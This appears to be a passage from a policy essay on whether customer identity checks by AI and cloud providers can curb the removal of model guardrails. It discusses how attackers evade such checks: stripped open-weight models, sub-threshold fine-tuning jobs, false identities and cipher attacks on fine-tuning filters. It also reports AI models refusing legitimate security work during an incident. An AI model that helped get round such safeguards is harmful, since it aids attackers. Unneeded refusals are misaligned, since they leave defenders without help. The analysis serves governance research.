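Many people also don't need to remove the guardrails themselves. They can download a copy of a model from which someone else has removed them, and some attacks don't require removal at all. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 helps to develop exploits with its safeguards in place, so an attacker who wants that help doesn't need to run a fine-tuning job that a company could notice.

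A check on a developer's own service can do little once the model's weights are out, as Z.ai's plans for GLM-5.3 show. In August 2026 the company said it would offer the model's most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users, through a "trusted access" programme, as Baptista and Chen reported. After the weights came out later that month, the programme could still control who used those functions on Z.ai's servers, but it could not restrict people who had downloaded the model.

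Defenders of customer checks can reply that the largest models are too big to run at home. Forkast reports that the weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, even though each of the 2.8 trillion weights is stored in only about four bits. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would nearly fill 18 of them. Most people who want to remove Kimi K3's guardrails, or run a copy without them, will therefore have to rent machines from a company that could check its customers.

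In CTC Sentinel (2026), Hadley calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". Someone with enough hardware could remove the barrier for other people by hosting a model stripped of its guardrails, perhaps in a country with permissive laws. Those users would need only an account, and Abliteration AI already sells this kind of access to a modified GLM-5.3.

Smaller models may also be good enough for a lot of crime. Uren thinks that the hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could now automate his attacks to the same degree with Qwen 3.6, running on his own machine. Uren cites no test of this, but if he is right, checks on rented hardware would miss much ordinary hacking. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a similar argument by Alexander, who thinks capable open-weight models have made oversight through cloud providers partly obsolete because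 people no longer depend on a few such companies to run AI.

### How small the job is

Proposals for cloud providers mostly rely on the amount of computing a customer uses. A rule of thumb gives the amount that training takes:

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

For each token, a model performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Only the active weights count, meaning those the model uses for a given token. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights at a time. If someone fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens, an assumed amount equal to nearly 70 books, the job would take

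6 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is about one 50-millionth of the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's executive order. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that a California bill that the governor vetoed used the same number.

Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 used much more computing but was also far below the threshold. Part of the difference is probably that its GPU-hours include trial runs and tests, which the rule of thumb leaves out.

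A threshold low enough to catch the Kimi K2 job, say 10¹⁸ operations, would also catch almost anyone who rented one chip for an afternoon. A modern AI chip performing 400 trillion operations a second reaches that total in 42 minutes. Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme would miss malicious uses of less advanced models, but they say a threshold covering all AI models would produce too much information to be useful. They would leave those uses to other safeguards.

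Adding up a customer's use over time doesn't help either. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits in which a provider calculates each customer's total operations by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the time in seconds, then reports the total twice a year. A customer who kept one chip busy for six months would use about 6 × 10²¹ operations, and the Kimi K2 job would account for 0.03 per cent of that. The report could also arrive months after the job. Such audits are designed for, and suited to, finding restricted customers who rent far more computing than the rules allow.

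Running a stripped model may be easier to notice than making one, because an attacker without hardware has to keep renting it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that providers could automatically monitor for unusual patterns of computing. This might work for tasks that are prone to misuse and need a lot of computing, such as searching code for flaws. But a security firm searching its clients' code would produce much the same pattern, so the provider would still have to find out who the customer is and what the work is for.

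### Identity and intent

An ID check does not show what a customer plans to do. The hacker in Uren's example told the models that he was running an authorised test, and they could not check this. Uren concludes that nobody can tell lawful security work from criminal hacking without more context. The hacker had left a CV with his full name and education on a server he used for the attacks. He had a real identity to show, so an ID check alone might have let him through.

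The higher levels of verified access require professional evidence, which a lone attacker with no client would find harder to produce. The case therefore supports checking whether the work is authorised as well as who is asking.

A cloud provider is in a weaker position. Egan and Heim propose that it ask customers for an overview of their plans, but concede that the answers can be hard to verify. Some providers offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Such a provider could know a customer's verified name and stated purpose and still have no way to check that purpose against the customer's actual work.

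Criminals are also a small minority of customers, which makes even a fairly accurate check hard to use. Suppose 100,000 people ask for help with exploits, 100 of them are criminals, and a check flags 80 per cent of the criminals and 2 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 80 criminals and 1,998 honest customers, so about 96 per cent of its flags would be wrong. The company could turn away about 25 honest customers for each criminal, or pay staff to investigate all 2,078 cases. Better evidence, such as a contract for the work, would reduce mistakes but take longer to collect and read.

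### False names and foreign providers

Customers can use false identities or buy access from a reseller, so a verified name may not belong to the person doing the work. A customer refused by one provider can go to another, or split the work among several in different countries.

Providers could catch some of this by sharing information. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a sharing platform as likely necessary for its audits to work. Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict what rival companies can tell each other, and want the government to publish guidance. They also suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies identify shared customers without revealing the rest of their customer lists. A foreign provider that prefers to keep the business would not be bound by any of these measures.

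Field experiments cast doubt on the success of know-your-customer (KYC) checks in finance, which supporters of international rules often cite. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, calls KYC for AI computing "a natural extension of its success in finance".

Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour*, report two rounds of an experiment with firms that set up companies for clients. The researchers posed as consultants and emailed the firms to ask for a shell company, which has no real business and can hide its owner. International standards call for such companies to be traceable to their real owners. In 2010–11, 8.7 per cent of 7,146 approaches led to an offer that required no identification. In 2020–21, after a decade of stricter rules, the figure was 10 per cent of about 5,400 approaches. On average, a customer would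 have needed about 11 attempts to get such an offer in the first round and ten in the second.

The list of firms changed between the rounds, so the small rise may mean nothing, but the results show no improvement. In the first round, firms in the rich OECD countries also did worse than those in offshore financial centres. It took about ten approaches to get an untraceable company from firms in the OECD countries and more than 25 from firms in the offshore centres.

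The banks did little better. For *Banking bad*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up real shell companies and used them to ask internationally connected banks around the world for accounts. Some companies looked like obvious risks for corruption or terrorist financing, and others looked harmless. Banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely, but these banks barely distinguished between the two groups. ICIJ (2021), a network of investigative journalists, reports that the banks tended to accept or reject the riskiest applicants without looking into their backgrounds. In about a third of the replies that asked for documents, the banks did not specify that the documents had to identify the company's real owner.

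These experiments measured replies to emails, and a bank might have asked for more before opening an account. The results are still discouraging for AI companies, because banks have legal duties, inspectors and decades of practice, while most checks on AI customers are voluntary and new.

### Recognising harmful training

A fine-tuning service can inspect the training examples but may not understand them. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), services have mainly used automated classifiers that scan a customer's examples and reject the set if they flag too much of it. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, concluded that defences which judge training examples one at a time cannot reliably prevent misuse of these services.

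That conclusion does not cover tests of the finished model, where customer checks could help too. A service that knows several accounts belong to one customer can judge the jobs from those accounts together, and it can keep an expelled customer from returning under another account.

### A rough estimate of the effect

A simple model combines these problems:

net reduction = share of attempts that use a checked service × share of those that the checks stop × share of the people stopped who find no substitute

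Nobody has measured these shares. Suppose that half of all attempts to remove a model's guardrails go through a company that checks its customers, that the checks stop 60 per cent of those, and that one in ten of the people stopped finds no other way:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.03

Suppose that, out of 100 attempts, 50 go through a company that checks its customers, and the checks stop 30. Of those 30 people, 27 then download a copy with the guardrails already removed, use another provider or find their own hardware, and three give up. If everyone else succeeds, the checks have reduced successful attempts by 3 per cent.

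The table shows what happens when one of the assumed values changes.

| Assumption | Use a checked service | Stopped | No substitute | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Every attempt uses a checked service | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Checks stop every attempt they cover | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Half of those stopped find no substitute | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 15% |
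| None of those stopped finds a substitute | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 30% |

Substitution matters most because it has the most room to change. Perfect checks would raise the reduction from 3 per cent to only 5 per cent, because most of the people they stopped would use a substitute. Removing every substitute would raise it to 30 per cent, even if the checks stayed the same.

The availability of substitutes depends largely on the model. For one as large as Kimi K3, we might assume that 90 per cent of attempts need a checked service and that 40 per cent of the people stopped have no alternative. If checks again stop 60 per cent of the attempts that need a checked service, the reduction is about 22 per cent. For a model that runs on a laptop, we might assume that only 10 per cent of attempts need a checked service and that 2 per cent of the people stopped have no alternative, which gives a reduction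 of about 0.1 per cent. Substitutes would be harder to find if hosting sites removed stripped copies quickly or if companies refused to run such models for customers. Each new open model that is both strong and small would make substitutes easier to find.

The estimate treats all attempts as equally dangerous, which they are not. People with little skill are more likely to choose a convenient commercial service and less likely to find a way round a refusal, so the checks probably work best on them. A skilled criminal group can avoid the checks more easily, so a 3 per cent fall in attempts could mean a much smaller fall in serious attacks.

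Customer checks are especially weak at keeping stripped copies off the internet. Suppose 20 groups each try to strip a popular model and publish the result, and the checks permanently stop each group with a probability of 90 per cent, far better than the values above. The chance that at least one group succeeds is still

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

and one published copy is enough for everyone else.

Checks on the people who run large stripped models do not have this weakness, because every user needs either hardware or a host. Hadley argues that companies which run models for others are well placed to investigate customers who use stripped ones on a large scale. *Beyond Training* points out that training customers are usually few, easy to identify and committed to long jobs, while a company that runs models receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software. Such a company can reasonably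 ask who is renting a whole server for a month, but it would struggle to investigate every subscriber who asks a few questions a day.

### What the checks still do

The banking evidence looks better if the aim is to catch offenders. In *No Country for Dirty Money*, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) studied the Financial Action Task Force's inspections of national rules. The Task Force inspects each country about once a decade, on a timetable set well in advance, and countries make most of their improvements around that time. The researchers could therefore compare recently inspected countries with others. Detection of money laundering and enforcement against it rose by 31 per cent in the inspected countries, but the researchers found no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over the next four years.

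That does not prove that the rules failed to reduce crime. The crime data are unreliable, and four years may be too short to show an effect. Stricter rules might also deter some crimes while helping to detect more of the others, leaving the recorded total almost unchanged.

Customer checks on AI companies could help investigators in a similar way. Egan and Heim want providers to keep records of both the customers they accept and those they refuse. The investigators of the ARTEX campaigns had to rely on the attackers' carelessness. A more careful attacker who rented a machine from a provider with verified accounts would still leave a name and a payment record. The name might be a reseller's, but the police would have someone to question.

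Deterrence is harder to measure. Authorities intercept an estimated 0.1 to 1.1 per cent of illicit funds, but Fracassi and colleagues note that this figure leaves out criminals whom the rules discourage or force into more expensive methods. The 3 per cent estimate has the same gap, because it covers only people who make an attempt. Someone who is merely curious, or who has a career to lose, may never try if they must first hand over a passport, and nobody has counted such people.

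Checks also delay attackers. Uren describes how police operations against criminal software services often shut them down only temporarily. The malware service Bumblebee, which police disrupted in May 2024, was back by October. SystemBC returned within three months and DanaBot within six. Even so, the services' customers had to rebuild their methods around other tools, and some sellers restricted whom they would supply. A refused AI customer may likewise lose a few weeks or settle for a weaker model. That delay helps most when defenders are rushing to install a security fix. A refusal could also end a beginner's attempt, since a beginner may not know where else to look.

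A verified identity also makes monitoring more useful. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes a system that would inspect and keep a customer's logs only when a precise automated filter detected a particular kind of misuse. The company can decide more easily how to respond to a flag if it knows whether the account belongs to a hospital's security team or to somebody who gave only an email address.

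### What honest customers pay

In banking, these benefits come at a high price. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) finds that the rules affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times what the authorities recover. Comparing costs with recovered money is harsh because it leaves out the crimes that the rules prevented. Fracassi and colleagues find that inspections reduced countries' cross-border trade by 3.7 per cent over four years but raised foreign direct investment by 8.1 per cent.

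Egan and Heim expect their scheme to be cheap because it would apply to only a handful of very large customers. A scheme broad enough to cover guardrail removal would have to check many ordinary customers, as banks do.

Those customers would also lose some privacy. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in 2024 that KYC for cloud providers conflicts with privacy rules, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*. Providers also have a commercial reason to resist KYC, because they sell confidentiality to their customers.

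Storing identity documents is itself a risk. *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* (Geudens, 2026) describes how criminals bribed overseas support staff of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to steal customers' data, a theft the company disclosed in May 2025. The stolen data included images of government identity documents, which show details that a person cannot change as they would a stolen password, such as a date of birth and a face. Even customers with perfect security habits could have been among the victims.

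Geudens opposes mandatory identity checks in general. The Coinbase theft alone doesn't justify that position, but it is a strong reason to keep as little customer data as possible. European anti-money-laundering rules require financial firms to keep customers' documents for five years after the relationship ends. AI companies that check customers voluntarily could delete the document images after verification, unless another law required them to keep them. They would then have less evidence to give investigators, but a record of the customer's name and the result of the check would preserve much of it.

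Delays do the most harm in an emergency. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that AI let its team finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. According to Fortune (2026), the company later revealed that Anthropic's Opus and Fable had refused much of this work. Even Anthropic's two-day target for verified access would be too slow for a team in that position, unless it had applied before the attack.

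Approval can be much quicker. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic approved three hours after its safeguards had blocked their work. In the newsletter's view, the deciding factor was published work tied to a known organisation. If so, the process is easiest for people with an established reputation, and a capable newcomer may wait longer or be rejected. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block some permitted work.

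The product engineer who writes as techtipsy complains that criminals need no approval because they can use open models with their guardrails removed. This is true for any task an open model can do. For attacks that are still beyond open models, a criminal has to get past a closed model's checks or do without its help. The delays that checks cause for defenders are easiest to justify while open models lack the ability. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, so developers have reason to review their checks a few times a year and relax those that cover abilities open models now have.
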